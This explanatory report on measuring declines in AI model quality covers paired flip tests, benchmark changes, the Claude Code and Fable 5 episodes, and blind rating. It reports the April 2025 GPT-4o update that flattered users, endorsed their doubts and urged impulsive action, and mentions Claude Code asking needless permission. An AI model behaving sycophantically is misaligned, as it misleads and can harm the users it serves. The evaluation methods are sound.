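The most detailed complaint of that spring came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD. On April 2 Laurenzo posted an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 actions. According to VentureBeat, Laurenzo's main claim was that the model's estimated depth of reasoning fell sharply starting in February, and that it left more work unfinished and made more edits without research.

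Two of the measures did not depend on estimates of the model's reasoning. The average number of times Claude read code before editing it fell from 6.6 to 2, according to Claw Times, which relays a report in The Register. An automatic check for behaviour such as stopping too soon or asking for needless permission recorded no violations before March 8, then an average of 10 a day until the end of the month. The earlier count would also be zero if the check was not yet running, so an overseer would want to know when Laurenzo installed it.

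Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, thanked Laurenzo for the analysis but disputed its conclusion. He said the February 12 change cited in the complaint only hid the reasoning from view and did not reduce it. This was a serious objection to one part of the analysis, because hiding reasoning would shrink the visible record even if the model reasoned as much as before. But the objection does not apply to the count of code reads, because those are actions rather than displayed thoughts.

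Cherny also named two changes that probably did affect users: the lower default effort, and a change on February 9 that let Opus 4.6 adjust how much it reasoned for each task. The later postmortem confirmed much of what Laurenzo had reported. Claude Code had got worse in March, and the rise in violations began four days after Anthropic lowered the default effort. The bug that discarded reasoning was also active when Laurenzo posted the analysis, but it began too late to have caused the initial decline.

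The postmortem did not confirm the alleged decline in February, when none of the three changes it described was in effect. The February 9 change, which the postmortem did not discuss, remains a possible cause. Laurenzo's own work may also have changed, although Laurenzo described it as very consistent. The logs were good evidence that the product behaved differently, but much weaker evidence of why.

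### Claude Fable 5 in summer 2026

Users of Claude Fable 5 sometimes got an answer from a different model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with automatic classifiers to catch requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. If a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead.

Users could see those switches, but they could not see another restriction. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker help with some requests about building advanced AI models. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page document about the model and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of protest, the company apologized and promised to make the restriction visible. Two months earlier, it had written in its Claude Code postmortem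 that it never intentionally degrades its models. An AI researcher who complained of oddly poor answers on June 9 could have been right, and testing the model on ordinary requests would not have shown it.

The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 on June 12, after Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. It returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) warned that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocked a request, Anthropic would tell the user and send the request to Opus 4.8.

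Mercor, a company that tests AI models, measured Fable 5 before and after the change. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that almost all of the drop in scores was in one kind of work.

| Tasks | June | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging from a running system's records | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Connecting software systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

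A programmer who used Fable 5 for debugging and a consultant who used it for reports would have given opposite accounts of its service in July, and both would have been right. This pattern closely matches Anthropic's warning, so the classifier is by far the most likely cause.

The scores alone do not show how many tasks the classifier interrupted. If every interrupted task counted as a failure, interrupting about 28% of the debugging tasks would produce the drop. If Opus 4.8 took over and solved 45% of the interrupted tasks, roughly its overall score on Mercor's software tasks, the classifier would have had to interrupt nearly 80% of the debugging tasks. Both figures assume the interrupted tasks were of average difficulty.

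The way an evaluator treats blocked requests can greatly change a model's score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that when the testing company Vals AI ran the June version of Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.2% if Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.6% if they counted as failures. Two evaluators who treated blocked questions differently could therefore have reported scores that looked like a sharp decline, even though the model had not changed.

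Evaluators could tell from the logs which model had answered. Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in an entry separate from the answer, so they had to search for it. The restrictions changed again with the next version. In September, *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 "does security work now".

### How to search for the cause

In these cases, nearly every cause began as an attempt to improve something else, such as speed, cost, security or safety. This suggests that an overseer should start with a dated list of changes in every layer, including routine ones that nobody expected to affect quality. With such a list, someone at Anthropic could have seen on August 29, 2025 that complaints and the routing of requests had changed on the same day.

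Knowing when a problem began narrows down the possible causes but seldom leaves only one. In March 2026, Claude Code users complained that they were reaching their usage limits too fast, and three changes could have contributed. On March 6, Anthropic had shortened the time for which it stored some conversations for cheap reuse. On March 26, it tightened the limits for weekday mornings, Pacific time. The same day, it introduced the fault that discarded reasoning, and it believes this fault also used up the limits faster.

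An overseer can tell the two changes of March 26 apart by their symptoms. The new limits applied only at peak hours, so they could not explain a problem on a Sunday. The fault occurred only in sessions idle for over an hour, which rules it out as the cause of a problem in a session without a break. The overseer could sort the complaints by time of day and by whether the session had been idle, and see which group had grown.

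Investigators then have to reproduce the problem on the version the public uses, under the conditions in which it occurs. Many Anthropic employees had been running a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, and the company has since promised to move more of them to the public one. Even a test of the public version would have missed the lost reasoning if the tester never left a session idle. Investigators also need to know which version the complainant was running, because people who had not installed the April 20 update could still have had the brevity instruction after Anthropic withdrew it.

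Once the problem appears reliably, the investigators can switch off recent changes one at a time and see when it stops. This works if a single change is responsible, or if two changes do harm only in combination, because removing either one then fixes the problem. It fails if either of two changes is enough to cause the problem on its own. Suppose a tool's success rate was 90%, and change A or change B would each lower it to 80%, with no further loss from having both. Switching off only A or only B leaves the rate at 80%, so neither appears responsible. Adding the changes one at a time to the old version would reveal both, but it would miss changes that do harm only in combination, so it is safest to test in both directions.

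Investigators can rarely test every combination. Sixty on/off switches have more than a billion billion combinations, so it helps to remove unnecessary switches first, as OpenAI did. When users can install old releases, investigators can also test the middle release, keep whichever half must contain the change, and repeat. This finds the first faulty release among 40 in at most six tests. Outsiders can't reinstall last month's servers, so this method is of little use to them for faults in routing or hardware.

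Individual reports can reveal faults too rare to noticeably change an average. To trace these faults, investigators need a record of the model, server, software version and settings used for each request. They also need to compare each group of machines' share of bad reports with its share of all requests, because a group that handles 30% of requests will produce about 30% of the bad reports even if nothing is wrong with it. OpenAI's new feedback form accepted good results as well as bad ones, which allows a similar comparison among the people who send reports.

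### What an all-clear covers

An investigation that finds nothing rules out only the causes it examined, under the conditions it used. In its October review, OpenAI tested every Codex version from 0.40 to the latest and found equal performance on a number of tests. Version 0.43, one of those tested, had introduced the fault that Fitch later found. The test machines presumably did not depend on the deleted settings, so the tests could not reveal the fault. Moving employees to the public version would have helped only if some of them had computers set up like those of the affected users.

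People can also stop searching too soon once they find one cause. On September 9, 2025, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a running notice to users, listed two faults as resolved and said the company was still monitoring reports about Opus 4.1. Three days later, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the models affected by one of those faults. The full account then described a third fault, which had affected Opus 4.1 in late August. The first notice was incomplete but not wrong, because Anthropic had not treated the Opus 4.1 reports as resolved.

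Users may keep complaining after the repairs, as they did in April 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes one who welcomed Anthropic's explanation but doubted that the company had found every problem, because Claude Code had been "barely usable" for the past couple of days. That user might have been running old software, had bad luck or run into a fourth fault, and no one could tell which from the three repairs.

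An all-clear should reassure an overseer more if the search was likely to find a real fault. Suppose the overseer is initially 60% sure that there is one. If the search would find 70% of such faults and finds none, the probability falls to 0.6 × 0.3 ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4), or about 31%. If the search would find only 20% of them, it falls only to about 55%. An all-clear is therefore more useful if it lists the versions, settings and kinds of computer that the investigators tested, as OpenAI's did in part. A scientist whose libraries are in an unusual place can then see that nobody has tested a machine like theirs.

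## Testing the old and new versions on the same tasks

A search for causes can find nothing even when quality has fallen, so an overseer also needs to measure any decline directly. The best way is a paired test, which runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and compares them task by task. This requires a reference version, which is an unchanged copy of an earlier version of the system or a saved set of its outputs. People who lack one tend to compare today's score with an earlier published score, but the two often measure different things.

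### The BridgeBench scores

The test result that spread during the Claude Code complaints of April 2026 came from BridgeBench, a coding benchmark that includes a test of how often models make things up. BridgeMind, the team behind the benchmark, announced that Opus 4.6 had dropped from second place to tenth within a week and said this proved the model was "nerfed", a gamers' word for deliberately weakened (quoted in Okoth, 2026, *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*).

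The earlier score of 83.3% came from six tasks and the later 68.3% from thirty. Paul Calcraft, an outside software and AI researcher, compared only the six tasks that both runs included. On those, VentureBeat reports, the score went from 87.6% to 85.4%. (The figures of 83.3% and 87.6% both describe the first run, so they presumably follow different scoring rules.)

Nearly all of the apparent fall could have come from the added tasks. If the 85.4% and 68.3% scores are on the same scale, the model averaged about 64% on the 24 new tasks. If it had also scored 64% on them a week earlier, its first result on all thirty would have been 68.7%, and the fall would have been 0.4 points instead of 15. Nobody knows what it would have scored on them then, because nobody ran them.

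Even the 2.2-point drop on the shared tasks is weak evidence of a decline. It amounts to losing 13 points on one of the six tasks, and Calcraft found that it came mostly from a single fabrication. Without repeat runs to show whether the model would make the same fabrication again, the comparison could neither establish a decline nor rule one out.

### Benchmarks that change under the same name

BridgeMind at least published the number of tasks, but changes to a benchmark are often harder to see. Snorkel AI, for example, compared the results of 14 pairings of agent and model on versions 2.0 and 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks. Most pairings did better on 2.1, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1 points. Anyone who compared that pairing's old score on 2.1 with a new one on 2.0 would have seen a large drop, even if only the benchmark version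 had changed.

According to Terminal-Bench, version 4.0 of the benchmark has new limits on time, processors and memory. Its makers also repaired some tasks and removed "saturated" ones, which are so easy that they don't distinguish the leading models. Removing easy tasks lowers every model's score. For example, a model that solves 80 of 100 tasks, including 30 that every model solves, will score 71% once those 30 are removed.

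The computer that runs the test can also affect the score. An agent writes programs, installs software and runs it, so a good answer can fail on a machine with too little memory. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* describes internal experiments in which Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores differed by six points between the setups with the most and least computing resources. Scoring rules can have an even larger effect, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* showed with the blocked answers of Claude Fable 5.

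An overseer could try to keep the tasks, scoring and machines constant from one year to the next, but it is safer to rerun the reference version whenever the new version is tested, because any change in these conditions then affects both versions.

### GPT-4 in 2023

People can misread the result even when a reference version is available and both versions get the same questions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI still offered to programmers. Many users already believed the model had got worse, and they took the paper's first draft as confirmation.

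For the most striking result in that draft, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% of the time in June.

All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested both versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They left out any with a factor below 30, so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March version almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed composite. In their view, neither version could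 do the task, and the only change was in which answer it guessed.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou added 500 composite numbers of their own to the October draft.

| GPT-4's correct answers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 prime numbers | 488 | 12 |
| 500 composite numbers | 352 | 499 |
| Accuracy on all 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The March version recognized 70% of the composites, which suggests some ability, but it could have done about as well by looking only at the last digit. The researchers drew the composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and every other number prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. This doesn't prove that the model worked that way, but it reconciles the two sets of results.

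The model may still have lost something useful. The prompt told it to think step by step. In March its replies averaged 638 characters, and without that instruction its accuracy was only 59.6%. In June its replies averaged four characters, and the instruction made no difference to its accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the short replies but considered them a side issue, because even the long ones usually listed the possible divisors without trying them. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, however, read eight of the March answers and found the logic mostly sound and seven of the conclusions right. OpenAI's older model, GPT-3.5, improved on the same 1,000 questions, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

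The code results depended even more on the scoring. The researchers tested GPT-4 on 50 easy programming problems, asked for code and nothing else, and sent each reply unedited to an automatic judge. The judge accepted 52% of the replies in March and 10% in June. The June version had begun to put quotation marks and a label around its code. These display the code neatly in a chat window but stop it from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first draft counted such replies as failures without checking whether the code was correct. When the researchers later removed the extra text, the share of correct programs rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

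So the same replies can be scored as a fall of 42 points or a rise of 18. A product that ran GPT-4's code automatically would have broken in June, while a person who copied the code from the screen would have got better programs.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain such results by separating capability from behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in a long, expensive first round of training that the company does not repeat. Later, cheaper rounds of fine-tuning can change which capabilities the model displays in response to a given prompt. They concede that the distinction is little comfort to a user whose prompts have stopped working.

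For an overseer, the distinction between format and content mainly affects the remedy. The overseer can score each output twice, once as the user receives it and once after correcting the format. If only the first score has fallen, a new prompt or a few lines of software may solve the problem. If both have fallen, the content of the answers has got worse, at least with those prompts.

### Counting the flips

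Once both versions have taken the same test, the overseer has to decide whether a lower score is due to more than chance. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, adapted from a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the tasks that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, called flips.

1. Run both versions on the same tasks and mark each answer right or wrong.
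2. Count the losses, which are tasks that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. Call this number *b*.
3. Count the gains, which are tasks that the old version got wrong and the new one got right. Call this number *c*.
4. Ignore every task on which the two versions had the same result.
5. Work out how likely it is that *b* or more of the *b* + *c* flips would be losses if each flip were equally likely to go either way.

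The last step works because the fall in accuracy is exactly (*b* − *c*) divided by the number of tasks. If the new version is as good as the old, losses and gains are equally likely, and the flips behave like tosses of a fair coin. If it is worse, losses make up more than half of the flips in the long run. With *n* = *b* + *c* flips, the probability in step 5 is

p = [C(*n*, *b*) + C(*n*, *b* + 1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)] ÷ 2ⁿ,

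where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The test is one-sided, which means that it looks only for a decline. An overseer who accepts a 5% rate of false alarms concludes that there has been a decline when p is below 0.05.

Suppose that two versions take a test of 1,000 tasks, with these results.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 740 | 60 |
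| **Old version wrong** | 40 | 160 |

Accuracy has fallen from 80% to 78%. The result changed on 100 tasks, 60 of which went from pass to fail. A fair coin lands heads at least 60 times in 100 with a probability of about 0.028. That is below 0.05, so the drop is statistically significant in a one-sided test.

Someone who saw only the two percentages would probably treat them as independent results. The variance of each score is then its accuracy times its error rate, divided by 1,000. Adding the two variances and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.8 points for the difference. A 2-point drop is 1.1 standard errors, with a p of about 0.14, so the decline looks like noise. But this calculation allows for one version getting harder tasks than the other, which cannot happen when both are tested on the same tasks. The paired test excludes that possibility, and its standard error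 is 1 point.

The two percentages also don't show how many flips there were. The same drop of 2 points would give a p of about one in a million if it came from 20 losses and no gains, but about 0.09 if it came from 110 losses and 90 gains. To judge a published comparison, an overseer therefore needs the result for each task, which many evaluators do not release.

### Why an unchanged model flips

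An AI model's result on a task can flip even when nobody has changed the model. One reason is that models usually choose their words partly at random. Evaluators can turn off this randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, but some flips remain.

Rounding can make the same model answer the same prompt differently. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The order of a model's calculations can vary with the chip, the software and even the other requests the server is handling at that moment. Usually this makes no difference, but when two words are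 almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

Kübler and colleagues measured the effect on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, using 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. When they ran the same command a second time, 331 answers flipped, 163 for the worse and 168 for the better. All but three were on mathematics problems. Changing the chips or the serving software, which in theory should not alter the answers, raised the share of answers that flipped from 1.3% to between 2.4% and 2.8%.

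Agents vary more, because an early difference can send a long task down another path. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. The score of the same model in the same harness varied by 2.2 to 6 points depending on which run they picked. If a prompt worked last month and fails now, the system may not have changed, because unchanged systems also produce many such flips.

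### What the test found in compressed models

Kübler and colleagues mainly intend their method for checking compressed models. Companies often store a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run, and they want to know whether this makes its answers worse. The table gives some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Change | Losses | Gains | Accuracy (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (second run) | 163 | 168 | +0.02 | 0.63 |
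| Older chips | 327 | 363 | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit model | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit working memory | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit model | 1,816 | 1,378 | −1.73 | under 10⁻¹⁴ |

The 8-bit model and the 8-bit working memory caused almost the same number of flips, but only the 8-bit working memory lowered accuracy. A rule of thumb that flags a change when 5% of answers flip would have flagged both. One that ignores drops of less than 2 points would have missed both real declines in the table.

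The smallest decline the researchers report detecting was 0.3 points, in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, with 8-bit working memory. On 20,282 questions, it had 453 losses and 395 gains (p = 0.025). The researchers say such a drop can be "confidently attributed" to a real decline, which is too strong here. They tested thirteen compressed models, and even if compression had harmed none of them, there would have been a 28% chance of at least one p that low. But the same change clearly harmed the smaller model, so a small real decline is the more plausible explanation.

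This kind of test can detect a decline without revealing its cause. The 4-bit version of the larger model scored 18%, compared with 57% for the original. When the researchers spot-checked the 4-bit version in different serving software, the drop was much smaller, so most of it probably came from a bug in the first software rather than from the compression.

Pooling all the tasks can also hide a decline in one kind of work. One compressed version of the small model had 577 losses and 549 gains overall, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21). But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it had 17 losses and only 4 gains. Taken alone, that result would give a p of 0.004, which exaggerates the evidence because the worst of six benchmarks will often look bad by chance. Kübler and colleagues correct for this by simulating fair coin tosses for all six benchmarks many times and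 counting how often the worst simulated result is at least as bad as the worst real one. The corrected p is 0.014. In their simulations, pooling the tasks worked best when the decline affected every benchmark, and looking at the worst benchmark worked best when it affected only one. They suggest using both, along with a third method that falls between them, and raising the alarm if any of the three detects a decline. This catches more declines but also causes more false alarms.

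### How many tasks a test needs

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a decline of a given size if the decline is real. Kübler and colleagues give a formula for the power of the paired test. Solved for the number of tasks, at a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, it becomes

tasks ≈ flip rate × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ drop².

The figure 1.645 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.842 from the power. With a flip rate of 10%, detecting a drop of 3 points takes 0.1 × 6.18 ÷ 0.03², or about 690 tasks.

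| Real drop in accuracy | 5% of tasks flip | 10% flip | 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 340 | 690 | 1,400 |
| 2 points | 770 | 1,500 | 3,100 |
| 1 point | 3,100 | 6,200 | 12,400 |

Detecting a drop one-third as large takes nine times as many tasks. Detecting a 2-point drop with 1,000 tasks, as in the worked example, was slightly lucky, because a test of that size would detect such a drop only about 64% of the time.

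Very small tests can detect almost nothing. Four losses with no gains give a p-value of 1 in 16, so five losses with no gains is the minimum needed to get below 0.05. If each of BridgeBench's six shared tasks had counted as right or wrong, Opus 4.6 would have had to lose at least five of them to show a significant decline.

When tasks are scarce, running each one several times and counting every run as a new task produces false alarms. Suppose 100 tasks give 6 losses and 4 gains, which is no evidence of a decline (p = 0.38). If nine more runs simply repeated those results, the total would be 60 losses and 40 gains, and p would fall to 0.028, even though the extra runs added no new information.

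The right method is to average the runs of each task first. The overseer then takes the difference between the two versions on every task, randomly flips the signs of these differences many thousands of times, and counts how often the resulting average drop is at least as large as the real one. Kübler and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, running each question 24 times. When they cut the amount of text the model could process at once from 128,000 tokens to 32,000, its score fell by 7 points and the test detected the drop immediately. When they ran the unchanged model a second time, it scored half a point higher and the test correctly detected no drop. Repeated runs reduce the noise from the model's randomness, but they can't make up for having too few kinds of task.

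Another way to save money is to leave out tasks that never flip. The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on a set of 12,032 questions, with some randomness switched on, and 5,604 of the questions came out the same way every time. Leaving those out almost halved the test and kept between 86% and 89% of the flips that compression caused. But an overseer should keep some of the questions that the old version always gets right, because a new fault could spoil easy work. The ones it always gets wrong are safer to leave out, since the new version can't do worse on them.

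### When nobody kept the old version

Outsiders can seldom get a reference version of a commercial AI model. According to AI as Normal Technology, OpenAI kept its dated versions of GPT-4 available for only a few months. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) says that companies that provide models online rarely reveal which version is running.

The overseer can use stored outputs instead, if the prompts and settings were stored too. The overseer gives the same prompts to the current version and has the same grader mark the old and new outputs together. Old scores alone are not enough, because nobody can check or redo the marking. Chen, Zaharia and Zou published all of their prompts and GPT-4's replies, so anyone can still score the March and June answers by a different rule.

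Many users have saved old tasks without planning to. Programmers' session logs, like the ones Stella Laurenzo analysed, contain old requests and the model's work on them. Logs from different months cover different tasks, so restoring a project to its earlier state and repeating the old requests comes much closer to a paired test than comparing the logs does. Whoever runs the test should choose the requests at random, since people tend to remember and reuse those that went well.

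If only the old version's score survives, another model can help show whether the test has changed. Suppose a commercial model and an open one, whose weights anyone can download and keep, both took a benchmark last year. If both now score five points lower, the test or the machines running it have probably changed. If only the commercial model's score has dropped, a change in the test is a less likely explanation, though the drop could still be due to chance.

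If nothing survives from the old version, the overseer can test whether the system is good enough now, but not whether it used to be better. They can still start a record for future comparisons. Chishti and colleagues recommend grouping the test prompts by what could go wrong, running each several times, and recording the model's name and the date with every result. Their own trial shows why the repeats are needed. A piece of database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change. But identical prompts also passed in one run and failed in another, so the failure may have been ordinary variation between runs. A cheaper option is to record the probabilities a model assigns to its first token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these to detect very small changes in a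 model, but they don't show whether it has got worse.

### What it means to find no decline

If a paired test shows no decline, there was probably no decline larger than the test could detect on the tasks it contained. People often overstate this result by reporting that quality has not changed.

The overseer can calculate how large a drop the results rule out. If 1,000 tasks produce 50 losses and 50 gains, the measured change is zero with a standard error of 1 point, which rules out, with 95% confidence, a drop of more than about 1.6 points. With 200 tasks, 10 losses and 10 gains, the measured change is also zero, but the same calculation rules out only drops of more than about 3.7 points. Both results could be reported as "no significant difference", but if a 2-point drop would matter to users, only the larger test gives good evidence against one.

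Running more tasks of the same kind does not show whether quality has changed on other kinds. Claude Fable 5 scored almost the same on Mercor's 480 professional tasks before and after its suspension, but the model's service had become much worse at debugging. An evaluator would not have discovered this by repeating Mercor's test, however many times they ran it.

The instruction that limited the length of Claude Code's replies also passed Anthropic's first set of tests, and only a broader set showed a drop. The first result may have been accurate for the tasks it covered, but Claude Code's users were also doing other work.

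## Judging qualities that no test measures

A paired test is simplest when a grader can mark each answer right or wrong. Tact and candour are harder to mark, and a company can damage them without any of its test scores falling. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that had done well in tests and pleased the users who tried it. The only warning came from a few staff who had a vague but correct sense that something was wrong with it.

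### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update reached ChatGPT's users on April 24 and 25. The updated model flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to please or agree with the user too much is called sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of tasks, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Experts on the staff had spent time talking to the model, which the company calls a "vibe check", and some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy, so the company had no measurement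 of it to weigh against the users' approval.

OpenAI launched the update because of good results in the user trial, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the training signal that had limited sycophancy. The trial counted the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well in it.

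Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, including deception and personality problems, as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trial looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an early trial phase for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates.

OpenAI did not publish how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If that happens often, blocking every update that makes testers uneasy would hold back many good ones. But their unease was a good reason to run one more test. OpenAI could have shown people answers from the old and updated models, without saying which was which, and asked whether each answer flattered the user.

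### From an impression to a question

Someone who says a system "feels off" has not yet given the overseer anything to test. The overseer should ask for saved examples and ask which quality has gotten worse. If the person can't name it, comparing a few of the bad examples with older good ones may help.

Asking about a named quality matters because people can agree on what an answer is like and still disagree about whether they like it. In one case in *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared two answers. All seven found the first warmer and the second more direct, but they split four to three on which was better overall. This is a single illustration, but it shows how a question about overall preference can hide a change that everyone sees.

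The overseer then writes a short rating guide, so that the raters all judge the same thing. For sycophancy, it might have three levels:

- **0:** The answer agrees with the user only where the facts given support it.
- **1:** The answer adds undeserved praise, but its advice is sound.
- **2:** The answer endorses a claim or plan that it should have questioned.

The reporter's examples are useful for writing the guide but not for measuring the decline. The reporter chose them because they were bad, so even an unchanged system would probably do better on a second attempt. To measure it, the overseer needs a new random sample of ordinary requests, answered by both versions of the system.

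Both sets of answers should be collected through the route users take, because calling a model directly may bypass the harness and the routing. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that the route can affect sycophancy.

### Hiding which version is which

In a blind comparison, raters don't know which version produced which output, so a rater who has read that the new version is worse can't mark it down for that reason. The overseer removes the version names and dates and puts each pair in random order, in case raters favour whichever answer they read first. In some settings they don't, such as on Compar:IA, a public website run by the French government where people vote between two unnamed AI models. The answer labelled A won 49.94% of the decisive votes there. But randomizing is easy, and the overseer can't know in advance whether it is needed.

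Raters may still recognize a version by its style. To check, the overseer can ask them at the end to guess which version produced each answer. If they are right much more than half the time, the comparison was not really blind. Removing emojis and bold type makes recognition harder, but it can also remove what people are complaining about. If the complaint is about tone, it is better to leave the answers intact and accept that some raters will recognize the version.

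The form of the question matters too. For each item, *EmoStance* (2026) showed raters one conversation and two anonymous replies, asked a single question, and let them answer that both replies were good or that neither was. Without those options, a rater who sees no difference has to invent one. Separating "both good" from "neither" also shows whether two tied versions are both good or both poor.

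### What agreement between raters means

One rater's verdict might reflect only that person's taste, so the overseer needs several raters and a measure of how far they agree. The simple percentage of agreement can mislead. Suppose two raters each mark 20 of 100 answers as sycophantic and give the same verdict on 80 of the 100. Those 80 consist of 70 answers that neither marked and only 10 that both marked. If each had picked 20 answers at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, because they would both have left most answers unmarked.

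Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two raters, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale and works with any number of raters.

Agreement is often low when two versions are close in quality. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories by different AI models, without knowing which model wrote which story. Their alpha was 0.07, and any two of them agreed on 53.8% of judgments, compared with the 50% that coin tosses would give. An earlier study used the same rating guide on stories that differed much more in quality, and its alpha was about 0.72.

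Low agreement does not rule out a difference, because raters can have a modest average preference even when they agree little more often than chance. In the same experiment, GPT-5's stories won 60% of the overall votes against GPT-4o's at one setting and 63% at another, both statistically significant. If every reader had an independent 60% chance of preferring GPT-5's story in each pair, two readers would agree only 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time.

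The overseer still has to find out why the raters disagree. The guide may be too vague, the versions may be too similar, or the raters may be careless or want different things. Showing them some of the same pairs again in a different order helps to tell these causes apart. Raters who contradict themselves are guessing, but if they repeat their own choices and still differ from one another, they have different tastes, and an average hides the main result. One of the seven students chose stories from the newer "reasoning" models 80% of the time and another only 37%. If a company's users are divided like that, a new version can be clearly worse for one group and clearly better for another. It also helps to include a few pairs with an obvious difference, because if raters disagree even about those, the problem is the guide or the raters.

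High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The researchers also had AI judges score the stories. The combined judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, and all five judge configurations leaned the same way. Those 59 included 19 of the 20 pairs that compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with its predecessor, although human readers slightly preferred the predecessor. The judge gave higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences, which may partly explain the result. It had matched human ratings fairly well on the older stories that the researchers used to choose it. An overseer who wants a machine to do the rating should therefore check its ratings against people's on the outputs now being evaluated.

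### Hidden old outputs

Blind comparison works when outputs from both versions are available at the same time. Many organizations instead rate a sample of outputs every few months and watch the average. A fall in that average could mean that the outputs got worse or that the raters' standard shifted, as in Levari's experiments with coloured dots.

The remedy is to mix some stored old outputs, unlabelled, into the new batch. Suppose raters gave a set of outputs an average of 4.2 out of 5 in January and give new outputs an average of 3.8 in June. If the June batch also includes the January outputs, the difference between the two sets' June scores shows how much of the fall is real.

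| January outputs, rated again in June | Change in the standard | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | None | −0.4 |
| 4.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3.8 | −0.4 | None |

The change in quality is the June score of the new outputs minus the June score of the January outputs. In the middle row, half of the apparent fall is real. The same subtraction can reveal a decline even when the average stays the same. If the new outputs scored 4.2 in June, matching the January average, but the January outputs now scored 4.5, the raters would have become more lenient and quality would have fallen by 0.3.

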